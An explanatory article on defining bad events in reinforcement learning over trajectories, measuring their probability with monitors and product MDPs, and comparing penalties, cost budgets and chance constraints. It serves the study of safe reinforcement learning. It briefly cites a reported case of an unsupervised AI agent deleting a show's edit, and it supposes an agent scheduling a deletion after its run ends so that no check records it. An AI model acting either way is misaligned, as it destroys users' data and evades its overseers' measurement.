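# Bad events in reinforcement learning: defining undesirable outcomes over trajectories and measuring their probability

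## Agents, trajectories and the probability of an event

In reinforcement learning, a bad event is an outcome that an agent's designers want never, or almost never, to happen, such as a car hitting a wall, a robot falling over, or a program deleting files that have no copy. The designers define the event with a function that takes the complete record of one run and returns yes or no. The probability of the event is the share of a very large number of runs for which the function returns yes. This probability is specific to a particular agent in a particular environment, and designers can ask what it is before they retrain or deploy the agent.

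Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers usually evaluate an agent by the average reward it collects. When one kind of failure matters far more than everything else the agent does, they need to know the probability of that failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which a single accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the chance of a crash is above one in 100 million per mile, the company is better off not deploying the car.

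### The agent and its environment

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is the world those actions affect. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, while an observation is what the agent sees of it, which may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, makes this distinction because real agents often see only part of their surroundings. The agent acts based on what it observes, and the environment moves to a new state, partly in response and partly on its own. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given situation, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each available action and picks one at random according to those probabilities.

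Suppose a software agent has three steps to clean up a server. At each step, it backs up the data with probability 0.5, deletes the data with probability 0.001, or waits with probability 0.499. A deletion ends the run because nothing is left to clean up. The outcome to avoid is a deletion before any backup exists. In a similar accident, covered by Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server.

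The state of this environment is whether the data are still on the server and whether a backup exists. Every run starts with the data in place and no backup. Backups and deletions always work. The policy is the three probabilities, which are the same at every step and in every state, so the agent never checks for a backup before it deletes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define a policy more generally, as a function from the whole history of states and actions to a probability for each next action. Such a policy could rule out deletion until a backup appears in the history.

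A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Often the sum includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Suppose the designers of the server agent give it a reward of 1 for freeing disk space, with a discount factor of 0.9. Deleting the data at once then earns a return of 1, while backing it up first earns 0.9. Training on that reward alone would favour deleting without a backup, which is the behaviour the designers fear. This is one reason to define the bad event separately from the reward.

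The horizon is the number of steps a run can last. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes continual tasks, which can go on forever, from episodic tasks, which end when the system reaches a terminal state. Episodes can vary in length, as conversations with a chatbot do. The server agent has a horizon of three steps and may stop sooner.

A trajectory is the full record of one run: the states or observations and the actions, in order. It is also called a "run", "episode" or "rollout". Authors differ over what the record includes. OpenAI includes states and actions, Murphy adds the rewards, and Marklund and colleagues keep only the states, in an infinite sequence. This choice matters for bad events because a yes-or-no function can use only what the record contains. If the server's state showed whether the data remain but not whether a backup exists, a record of states alone would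 be "data present, data present, data gone" for both "back up, delete" and "wait, delete", although only the first run is safe. Recording the actions would distinguish the two runs, and so would adding the existence of a backup to the state. More generally, Murphy notes that one can always enlarge the state to hold whatever part of the past matters.

### The probability of a trajectory

Chance enters a run in three places. The start distribution, ρ₀, gives the probability of each possible first state. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in the current state. The transition probabilities, P, belong to the environment and give the chance of each next state after a given state and action. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is the product of all these numbers along the way:

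P(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here s₀ is the first state, a₀ the first action, s₁ the state that follows, and so on to the end of the run. The vertical bar means "given". We can multiply the factors because each is a probability given what has already happened. The formula holds if the next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property) and the policy's choice of action depends only on the current state. If the policy also depends on earlier states or actions, the history so far replaces the current state in the policy's factors.

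In one run, the server agent backs up, waits and then deletes. The start state is certain, so the first factor in the run's probability is 1. The environment's factors are also 1, because each action always has the same effect. The run's probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.499 × 0.001, or about 0.00025. Of the agent's 15 possible trajectories, eight contain no deletion. The other seven end with a deletion, one at the first step, two at the second and four at the third. The probabilities of all 15 add up to 1.

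Developers can usually compute the probability that their own policy gives to an action. The environment's probabilities, as Murphy notes, are usually unknown, since they describe how the rest of the world behaves. The formula still holds, but nobody can fill in all of its numbers.

### Events and their indicators

In probability theory, an event is a set of outcomes. When the outcomes are trajectories, an event is a set of trajectories, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those trajectories. For the server agent, the bad event contains three trajectories.

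| Actions | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.001 | 0.001000 |
| wait, delete | 0.499 × 0.001 | 0.000499 |
| wait, wait, delete | 0.499 × 0.499 × 0.001 | 0.000249 |
| Total | | 0.001748 |

No run can follow two of these sequences, so the probability of the event is the sum of their probabilities, about 0.00175, or one run in 572. If the agent continued after a deletion, each line would represent all the longer runs that begin with that sequence, and the total would not change.

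Counting deletions would give a different answer, because the agent deletes the data in about 0.0030 of runs and a backup already exists in about 42 percent of those. The delete action looks the same with or without a backup. Whether a run is bad depends on the order of its actions, which a small state machine called a monitor can track during the run.

The function that sorts the trajectories is the event's indicator. Write B(τ) = 1 if the trajectory τ belongs to the bad event and B(τ) = 0 if it does not. The expected value of B is its average over all trajectories, with each one weighted by its probability:

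E[B] = Σ P(τ) × B(τ)

Each trajectory in the event adds its own probability to this sum and every other trajectory adds zero, so the sum is the probability of the event. For the server agent, this is the total in the table. When states or actions are continuous, an integral replaces the sum and the argument stays the same.

Uesato and colleagues define the failure probability of a trained agent using an indicator that is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. The indicator depends on the initial condition of the run, such as the shape of a race track, and on a second variable that represents all the remaining randomness in the agent and the environment. An experimenter can choose the initial condition but cannot observe or control the second variable. In their simulated driving task, a failure is any collision with a wall. In their other task, a simulated humanoid has to stay on its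 feet, and a failure is any state in which its head drops below a fixed height.

The values 0 and 1 are a convenient convention. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) instead uses 1 for safe trajectories and −1 for unsafe ones. This function separates the runs just as well, but its average is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of an unsafe run. For the server agent, the average would be 0.9965, and a reader would have to subtract it from 1 and halve the result to get the event's probability.

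Written as an expected value, the probability has the same form as the expected return, with B in place of the return of each trajectory. Methods for estimating or changing an expected return can therefore be used for event probabilities too. Uesato and colleagues describe the probability of failure from a given start as the expected return of an adversary who receives a reward of 1 for a failure. They add that the rewards must not be discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later deletions in the table would count for less and the total would be 0.00165, which is not the share of runs with a deletion.

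### What the probability depends on

The indicator B is fixed once the designers have written it, but the event's probability also depends on the policy, the environment and the horizon. If the server agent checks for a backup and waits whenever it would otherwise delete the only copy, all three sequences in the table have probability zero, and so does the event. If the agent instead keeps its original policy but one backup in ten fails silently, "Back up, delete" splits into a safe trajectory and a bad one, and the bad one has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.00005. Across all such cases, the event's probability rises from about 0.00175 to about 0.00185, although the agent behaves as before.

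The effect of a longer run depends on the event. With the original policy and reliable backups, the probability of deleting uncopied data stays below 0.002 for runs of any length, because the first backup permanently removes the danger. The probability of a deletion of any kind keeps growing with run length, reaching about 63 percent over a thousand steps and approaching certainty in longer runs. An event probability therefore means little without the run length it applies to.

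Longer runs also make the trajectories too numerous to list. At fifty steps, the server agent would have more than two quadrillion. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* states that finding a policy's exact level of violation takes a lot of computation because it requires enumerating all possible trajectories. That is reasonable for an arbitrary indicator, but the server example has only a handful of states, so anyone who knows its transition probabilities can find the exact probability by working through the states step by step, without listing trajectories.

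### "Bad event" in learning theory

Proofs in learning theory also use the phrase "bad event", but there it typically means that some true value falls outside the confidence interval around a learning algorithm's estimate of it. *Multi-armed Bandit Learning on a Graph* (2022) and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) call the opposite case the "clean event". In *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, Zhang and Ji (2019) first show that their bad event is improbable. They then assume that it has not occurred and bound the regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns while learning than the best policy would earn. *EUBRL* (2025) allows each of six "undesirable" events a probability of at most δ/6, so that all six are absent with probability at least 1 − δ. A bad event over trajectories concerns what happens in the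 run rather than the accuracy of estimates, so the server agent could delete the only copy of the data even if every true value lay inside its interval.

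## Defining a bad event as a yes-or-no function of a trajectory

Formally, the indicator B of a bad event is a function from T, the set of all trajectories that an agent and its environment could produce, to the values 0 and 1:

B : T → {0, 1}

Trajectories are usually too numerous to list, so designers write B as a rule, such as "the agent deletes the data before making a backup". The rule must return yes or no for every trajectory in T, including ones nobody foresaw.

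Bad events go by several names. Uesato and colleagues call them failures, and researchers who work with formal rules call them violations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a yes-or-no random variable called "harm", which in a special case means reaching a harmful state. The essay *learning with catastrophes* reserves "catastrophe" for events so bad that nobody would accept even one, whereas B itself does not indicate severity. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (2022), a "bad event" is also a set of trajectories, those with at least one transition in a set F. F is used in a mathematical proof, and these trajectories need not harm anyone.

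### What the definition has to settle

A rule in plain English leaves several things open, including whether B depends on the true states of the environment or only on what somebody observed. If one backup in ten fails silently, a log of the server agent's actions still shows "back up, delete", which looks safe even when no working copy exists. Judging runs by this log would miss roughly one bad run in 18. It is better to define B on true states, but often only a simulator can provide them.

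The record may also need to include what the agent was asked to do. A deletion that is harmless when the user asked the agent to "wipe the old test server" may be disastrous when the user asked it to "free some disk space". In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026), which covers language-model agents, a trajectory is the sequence of the model's outputs and the environment's responses, and the judge that labels it safe or unsafe is also given the user's prompt.

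The definition of a bad event also depends on the horizon. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that researchers usually train and evaluate agents on episodes of finite length, while a deployed agent may have to carry on indefinitely. An infinite horizon would match deployment better, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes that the probability of eventually violating a safety rule is then often one. If the probability is one for both careful and careless agents, it can't help us choose between them. That paper therefore uses a finite horizon, and its guarantees cover only the next steps.

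Designers also have to say when a run begins and ends. If the server has already lost its data when the run starts, a rule about the final state would count the loss against the agent. An agent could also schedule a deletion for midnight and finish its run at eleven, in which case B is 0 unless the record continues past midnight.

The definition of a bad event also depends on whose actions count. If a technician deletes the uncopied data during the run, "uncopied data disappear" has happened, but "the agent deletes uncopied data" has not. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that follow formally written rules, builds its rules from basic true-or-false statements. In tasks with several agents, each statement carries an agent's number, so a rule can keep one agent out of a region and let another in. In one version of the robot-arm tasks, the rules mention only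 the gripper, so the rest of the arm could pass through a forbidden region without breaking any rule. In the other version, the arm has its own statements.

### Kinds of bad event

The simplest bad event is entering an unsafe state, such as the humanoid's fall in the experiment by Uesato and colleagues. B is 1 if any state in the trajectory belongs to the unsafe set. A bad event can also be a forbidden action, such as deleting anything on the server or, for a language-model agent, calling a tool it has no permission to use. In that case, B is 1 if the action appears anywhere in the trajectory.

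Sometimes each action is acceptable and only the order is wrong. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for robot arms, has a rule that the robot must not lift a jar off the table before closing it. Both actions are part of the task. The server agent's bad event has the same form.

A bad event can also be defined as a score crossing a threshold. In *ManiGuard*, a container counts as spilled when it has lost more than 15 percent of its contents. A container of liquid counts as no longer upright when it tilts by more than 15 degrees, and for some other objects the limit is 45 degrees. These limits are partly arbitrary, and adjusting one changes which runs count as bad and therefore the event's probability.

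A bad event can be defined by an average or frequency over many steps. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that splashes through puddles at speed, which its user may tolerate occasionally but not all the time. In one version of the example, a mild side effect has occurred if the car drove fast through puddles for more than 25 percent of its trajectory, even though no step is bad on its own.

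All of these are functions of a single run, so B cannot express a statement about many runs, such as "the agent deletes uncopied data in more than one run in a thousand."

### Violations that nothing later can repair

Most of these rules require that something bad never happens. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) called such requirements safety properties. One of his examples is that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. He contrasted safety properties with liveness properties, which require something to happen, for example that a program eventually stops.

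Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ such that

σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β.

The bad thing therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing after that point can undo it. Later authors call the part of the trajectory up to and including that point a bad prefix. For the server agent, "wait, delete" is a bad prefix, because a backup made afterwards would have nothing to copy.

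A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies it. One example is "the agent eventually makes a backup." The agent could always make a backup at the next step, so no number of waits proves that it never will. But if the run stops after three steps, "wait, wait, wait" is a failure to make a backup, and its probability is 0.499³, or about 0.124. When runs have limited length, an observer can always tell by the last step whether an event occurred, and for some events can tell sooner.

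Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their example is "until", an operator of temporal logic, which is a formal language for rules about order and time. In the usual, strong sense of "until", the rule "no deletion until there is a backup" forbids an early deletion and also requires that a backup eventually exist. Three waits in a row would violate this rule, so the event's probability for the server agent would be 0.126 instead of 0.00175. The "weak until" only forbids the early deletion. Peng and colleagues use the weak form because an idle robot would count as unsafe under the strong one.

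Rules about averages do not always have a bad prefix. If the car's run lasts exactly 100 steps, the 26th fast step through a puddle guarantees that the run breaks the 25 percent rule. If the run's length is not fixed, a long stretch of dry road can bring the share back under the limit, so the rule can only be judged on the complete run. A violation is easier to detect when the average is taken over a sliding window, because the first window over the limit breaks the rule regardless of what follows.

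### Monitors and the enlarged state

A program can check for a bad prefix during the run, often with very little memory. The monitor for the server agent has three states: "no backup", where it starts, "backed up" and "violated". After each action, it updates its state according to this table.

| Monitor state | Agent backs up | Agent deletes | Agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| no backup | backed up | violated | no backup |
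| backed up | backed up | backed up | backed up |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

If the run is "wait, delete", the monitor stays in "no backup" and then moves to "violated". If the run is "back up, delete", it moves to "backed up" and stays there. The monitor never leaves "violated", because every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad. B is 1 if the monitor is in "violated" when the run ends.

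*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses regular safety properties, whose bad prefixes a finite state machine can recognise. Some simple rules are not regular if runs can be arbitrarily long. For example, "the agent has never deleted more files than it has backed up" requires a count with no upper limit. Rules about a fixed-length window are regular if each step gives one of finitely many readings, but monitoring them can need a lot of memory. A monitor that detects more than five fast steps in a whole run needs seven states: the counts from zero to five, and "violated". To detect more than five in any window of 20 steps, it must also track when the fast steps happened, because each drops out of the window at a different time. A monitor that does this by storing the pattern of the last 19 steps must distinguish 16,664 patterns with at most five fast steps.

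The monitor's state can also be added to the environment's state. If the server's state shows only whether the data are still there, no set of states can distinguish "back up, delete" from "wait, delete". Pairing the server's state with the monitor's gives four possible combinations: data present with no backup, data present and backed up, data gone and backed up, and data gone with the monitor in its "violated" state. A run is bad if it reaches the last of these.

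Goodall and Belardinelli call the result a product MDP, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an environment with the Markov property. If s is the environment's state and q the monitor's, the pair changes as follows:

P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here L(s′) is the set of relevant facts that hold in the new state, and Δ is the monitor's transition table. The environment's transition probabilities are unchanged, and the monitor updates deterministically. This monitor takes facts about states as input, so a rule about actions requires the state to include the latest action. In the product, the probability of satisfying the rule is one minus the probability of ever reaching a pair labelled "unsafe". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same correspondence, with a monitor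 that reaches a final state in exactly those runs that violate the rule.

This conversion makes it possible to compute the probability of the bad event with standard methods for finding the probability of reaching a set of states. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the work grows only polynomially with the number of pairs. The conversion also gives the agent information it may need. A server agent that has no memory and sees only whether the data remain cannot delete after a backup without also risking a deletion before one. If it also sees the monitor's state, it can wait for "backed up" and then delete.

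In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), Alpern and Schneider showed how to tell from an automaton's structure whether the property it specifies is a safety or a liveness property.

### Labelling trajectories or labelling states

Mohit Prashant and Arvind Easwaran argue in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* that researchers should attach safety labels to trajectories and partial trajectories. They write that most earlier work measures safety by labeling states, treating a policy as probably unsafe if the agent enters a certain state. They consider this a good proxy but say it misses problems that arise from a sequence. Their example is a vehicle whose average speed over a set period exceeds a limit, which a single speed reading cannot show.

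The product construction answers the objection in principle, because it turns any regular rule about sequences into a rule about states, but the designer has to build the larger state, which may be too big to use. Srivastava and colleagues warn that enlarging the state to track a side effect can make the agent's main task intractable to plan. The designer may also not know what to track, since people often discover side effects only after deployment.

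Their own method learns the monitor from examples. People, or some other source of feedback, sort complete trajectories into categories of side effect, one of which is "none". A program translates each step into a few broad features, such as whether the car was moving fast and whether pedestrians stood near the puddle. A statistical procedure then fits a small state machine that reads these features and predicts the category when the run ends. The planner pairs the learned machine with the environment's state, as in a product MDP, and looks for a policy that limits side effects without losing too much of its original performance. In tests in two domains, this method outperformed the best earlier one. But the learned machine only approximates B, and it can misclassify trajectories unlike those in its training data.

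Prashant and Easwaran's experiments do little to test their argument for labeling trajectories instead of states. Their indicator can encode any rule about trajectories, but the experiments, on a simulated four-legged robot and a pole balanced on a cart, begin by choosing a set of unsafe states. Labels on states would have worked equally well for bad events of that kind. The case for trajectory labels therefore rests on examples like the speeding vehicle and the puddles.

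### Combining events

Designers usually care about more than one bad event. If B₁ and B₂ are the indicators of two events, three simple formulas give the combinations:

- "B₁ or B₂" has the indicator max(B₁, B₂);
- "B₁ and B₂" has the indicator B₁ × B₂;
- "not B₁" has the indicator 1 − B₁.

The probability of "not B₁" is one minus the probability of B₁. For "or", the probabilities add up, minus the part counted twice:

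P(B₁ or B₂) = P(B₁) + P(B₂) − P(B₁ and B₂) ≤ P(B₁) + P(B₂).

This inequality, called the union bound, holds for any number of events, however they are related. Let B₁ be the deletion of uncopied data, with probability 0.00175, and let B₂ be the event that the agent waits at its first two steps, with probability 0.2490. The bound on the probability of "B₁ or B₂" is 0.2507. The exact probability is 0.2505, which is lower because one trajectory, "wait, wait, delete", belongs to both events and the bound counts it twice.

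That trajectory is also the only one in which both B₁ and B₂ occur, so the probability of "B₁ and B₂" is 0.00025. Multiplying the probabilities of B₁ and B₂ would give 0.00044, which is much too high, because multiplication is correct only for independent events and events in the same run are rarely independent.

The union bound lets designers divide up an allowance for risk. *EUBRL* did this by giving each of six events a probability of at most δ/6. Goodall and Belardinelli similarly divide a total allowance of ε over an episode of T steps, giving each step ε/T. With many events or long runs, the shares become very small. If the individual probabilities are large, their sum can exceed one, which makes the bound uninformative.

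Monitors are also easy to combine. Running two three-state monitors side by side gives a machine with at most nine states, which can detect when either event has occurred or when both have. Negation is harder. Alpern and Schneider observe that the union or intersection of safety properties is also a safety property, but the complement of a safety property need not be. For example, in a run without a time limit, a monitor can detect that the agent has deleted the data as soon as it happens, but it can't confirm from any finite record that the agent never will.

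### Rules for a robot arm

*ManiGuard* combines most of these elements. It tests neural network policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. Its 200 basic tasks fall into six families. Each task also has four altered versions, with a different object colour, wording, object position or room, for a total of 1,000 scenarios. The safety rules stay the same across all five versions.

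Each task has one or more rules in temporal logic. The rule for jars, for instance, is that the jar stays on the table until it is closed, and that the robot never drops it or tips it over. Software turns each rule into a monitor with a "violated" state it cannot leave. A run breaks the specification if any monitor reaches that state, so the bad event is the logical "or" of the separate violations. The monitors read the simulator's true state, which the policies never observe directly. A run continues after a violation, so a robot can complete its task in a run that counts as a bad event.

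To avoid counting violations already present at the start, Peng and colleagues use software that checks the scene before a run against the rules that must hold at the outset, and moves the objects if the scene fails. They also count a run as unsafe only if its first violation comes at or after the robot's first contact with an object that matters to the task, so a jar that topples before the robot touches anything does not count against the robot. Read literally, this definition counts a whole run as safe after one early violation, even if the robot then causes more violations. This did not affect the results, because in every run with a violation the robot had made contact first.

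The results show how little a low event probability can mean by itself. On the unaltered tasks, three policies in their original form avoided violations in 78 to 83 percent of runs but completed at most 1.8 percent of them. Between half and four-fifths of their apparently safe runs were ones in which the robot never touched a relevant object. Among the runs in which it did, 30 to 54 percent contained a violation. The probability of a violation is therefore a product:

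P(violation) = P(contact) × P(violation given contact).

Further training on safe, successful demonstrations made policies more likely to touch something but less likely to commit a violation when they did. For the policy π0.5, the share of runs with contact rose from 41 to 84 percent, and the share of those runs with a violation fell from 54 to 21 percent, so the overall violation rate fell from 22 to about 18 percent. For another policy, SmolVLA, the overall rate rose from 17 to 37 percent, even though its violation rate given contact also fell. Peng and colleagues therefore give most weight to the share of runs that are both successful and free of violations. This share rose from almost zero to between 7.5 and 29.8 percent, depending on the policy. Among the successful runs of the trained policies, 6 to 21 percent still contained a violation.

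They also tried three of the trained policies on a physical arm, in twelve settings matched to simulated ones, with 30 runs per setting both on the arm and in simulation. Rates of safe success in simulation correlated strongly with those on the arm (0.88), but violation rates barely correlated (0.09). The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator decided whether each physical run had broken a rule, because the monitors need the simulator's state.

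## How a bad event differs from a penalty, a cost budget and a constraint

The indicator B identifies the bad runs, but designers must also decide how to weigh avoiding them against performance on the agent's task. There are four common ways to do this. In the formulas below, R is the return of a run and C is its total cost, usually the number of violations.

| Form | The agent maximises | Subject to |
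|---|---|---|
| Penalty | E[R] − λ × E[C] | no condition |
| Cost budget | E[R] | E[C] ≤ d |
| Chance constraint | E[R] | P(B = 1) ≤ δ |
| Ban | E[R] | P(B = 1) = 0 |

A penalty subtracts λ from the reward for every violation, so the agent still maximises a single number. A cost budget measures cost separately from reward and limits the average cost to d. An environment with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this among the most popular formulations in the field.

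A chance constraint limits the share of bad runs to at most δ. That share is the expected value of B, so Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues write both cost budgets and chance constraints as limits on the expected value of a function of the whole trajectory in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They stress that cost budgets and chance constraints are still not equivalent. The function can be almost anything. For example, in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run is bad if a score computed from it exceeds zero, and the score can depend on control effort or on how far from its target the run ends.

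A ban allows no bad runs, which can leave the agent with nothing useful to do. If one in ten of the server agent's backups fails silently, two independent backups will still both fail one time in a hundred. Only policies that never delete anything then satisfy the ban.

### Equal costs, different probabilities

Suppose runs last 100 steps and each step with a violation has a cost of 1. A burst policy commits 100 violations in 1 percent of its runs and none in the others. A steady policy commits one violation in every run. Both have an expected cost of 1 per run, but the probability of at least one violation in a run is 1 percent for the burst policy and 100 percent for the steady one.

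| Rule | Burst policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 per violation | loses 10 on average | loses 10 on average |
| Expected cost at most 1 | allowed | allowed |
| Event probability at most 5% | allowed | excluded |
| Ban | excluded | excluded |

The expected cost is a product:

E[C] = P(B = 1) × E[C given B = 1].

The expected cost is 0.01 × 100 for the burst policy and 1 × 1 for the steady policy. A cost budget limits only this product. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that it can therefore accept violations in every trajectory. A limit on the average share of unsafe steps has the same defect. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with such a limit and notes that meeting it is necessary but not sufficient for safety. Both policies in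 the example are safe in 99 percent of their steps, but every trajectory of the steady policy contains an unsafe step.

A strict enough budget does guarantee a low event probability. Every bad run has a cost of at least 1, so P(B = 1) cannot exceed E[C], and a budget of 0.05 keeps the event probability at or below 5 percent. Wachi and colleagues call such a substitute a conservative approximation, because it also excludes some policies that meet the chance constraint. For example, it excludes the burst policy, which has an event probability of only 1 percent but an expected cost of twenty times the budget.

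The burst policy is not safer in every sense. If the event were "more than ten violations in a run", its probability would be 1 percent for the burst policy and zero for the steady one, so the ranking would reverse. The event probability depends on the severity of a bad run only through the threshold that the designers choose.

### When the forms agree

If a run can cost at most 1, E[C given B = 1] is 1, and the expected cost equals the event probability. Designers can arrange this by charging a cost of 1 at the first violation and nothing afterwards. The server agent incurs this cost when the monitor moves into "violated", so its expected cost equals the event probability of 0.00175.

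Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, built their definition of risk this way. They choose a set Φ of error states and define the risk of a policy π from a starting state x as the probability of ever entering that set:

ρ(x) = P(some state of the run is in Φ, given that the run starts at x).

Entering an error state ends the agent's control. Adding one extra state, to which the process moves from any final state, turns the risk of entering an error state into an expected cost. This move has a cost of 1 if the final state is an error state and 0 otherwise, and all other moves have a cost of 0. The total cost of a run is therefore either 0 or 1, and its undiscounted expected value is the probability of entering an error state.

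This risk differs from the spread of returns, which many other "risk-sensitive" methods try to reduce. An agent that fails reliably has a high risk but predictable returns. In experiments on a grid, Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one heading for the goals as fast as possible.

Ending a run at the first error also removes whatever reward the agent would have collected later. If later rewards are positive, the loss acts as a hidden penalty, as Geibel and Wysotzki note about their grid. If they are negative, the agent gains by failing early. A monitor avoids this problem because the run can continue after the monitor counts the error.

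Discounting changes what the cost measures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that a discounted cost, incurred at most once per run, is a weighted average of the event probabilities for all possible run lengths. Each length is weighted by the probability that a run would have that length if it had a fixed chance of stopping after each step. The server agent's discounted total of 0.00165, at a discount factor of 0.9, is therefore the probability that the bad event would occur if each run also had a one-in-ten chance of stopping after every step.

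Another way to count each bad run once is to replace the sum with a maximum. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) marks each step with 1 if its state is unsafe and 0 if not. The expected sum of the marks is the expected number of unsafe steps, while the expected maximum is the probability of at least one unsafe step. If every violation has a positive cost, a budget of zero also bans violations, because the average of non-negative costs is zero only when violations have probability zero.

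### The exchange rate in a penalty

Subtracting a penalty λ once from the return of each run in which the bad event occurs makes the agent's objective E[R] − λ × P(B = 1). The agent then does better by accepting an extra probability Δp of the bad event whenever this raises its expected return by more than λ × Δp. With a penalty of 1,000, one more bad run in a thousand offsets a gain of one unit in expected return.

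This exchange rate depends on the scale of the rewards. The server agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earned 1 for deleting the data at once and 0.9 for backing them up first. With a penalty of 1 for deleting uncopied data, deleting at once earns 0, so the agent does better to back them up first. If the designers later raise the reward for freeing disk space to 100 but keep the penalty at 1, deleting at once earns 99 and backing up first earns 90. A limit of one bad run in a thousand would rule out deleting at once under either reward.

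Geibel and Wysotzki object to large negative rewards because the designer does not know how risky the resulting policy will be. Their algorithm instead takes a risk limit ω from the user and searches for a weight ξ on value. It maximises ξ × value − risk, starting from ξ = 0, where only risk matters, and raises ξ until the risk from some starting state exceeds ω. When value and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state.

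They tried this on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, where a move went in the wrong direction 21 percent of the time. With a limit of 0.13, the policy with the highest value exceeded the limit when starting from two of the other 25 squares. The algorithm found a policy that met the limit from all 25. However, the algorithm is a heuristic and was not guaranteed to converge in this setting.

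For some problems no penalty gives the policy that a chance constraint would choose. Suppose the designers can deploy one of three agents:

| Agent | Expected return | Event probability | Score with penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Moderate | 11 | 1% | 11 − 0.01λ |
| Bold | 20 | 2% | 20 − 0.02λ |

Under a 1 percent limit, the moderate agent is the best choice. With a penalty instead, the bold agent scores highest below 500 and the cautious agent above 500, and the moderate agent never does. If the designers may also toss a fair coin before each run to choose between the cautious and bold agents, they can do better under the same limit, with an expected return of 15 and an event probability of 1 percent. But at a penalty of exactly 500, these two agents and every mixture of them score 10, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the fair coin to any of the others.

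Chen and Paternain state that, outside special cases such as convex problems, a fixed coefficient need not lead to the constrained solution. Their algorithm adjusts the coefficient during training, raising it after unsafe runs and lowering it after safe ones.

A probability limit therefore still implies an exchange rate between reward and risk. Near the limit, each further reduction in risk lowers the reward the agent can get, by an amount that depends on the environment. The designer sets the probability rather than the exchange rate, which follows from it. If the limit is 1 percent, the agent has no reason to reduce the risk below that, and no gain in reward, however large, can justify a risk of 1.01 percent.

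### What Markov rewards cannot express

A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks designers can convey with such a reward. They considered three kinds: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward that conveys the task.

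One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, and if both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Using the same action in both states is then also optimal, so no Markov reward can make only the two desired policies optimal. For a similar reason, a Markov reward can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

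The grid task is easy to express as a bad event B, which is 1 if the agent ever changes direction. To detect it, a monitor needs to store only the agent's first direction and whether the agent has departed from it. If the monitor's state is added to the agent's position, a Markov reward can also express the task by penalising the first change. More generally, the probability of any event that a monitor can detect is the expected return of a Markov reward on the enlarged state. Abel and colleagues' result therefore counts against rewards on a state that omits relevant history, but it gives no general reason to prefer events.

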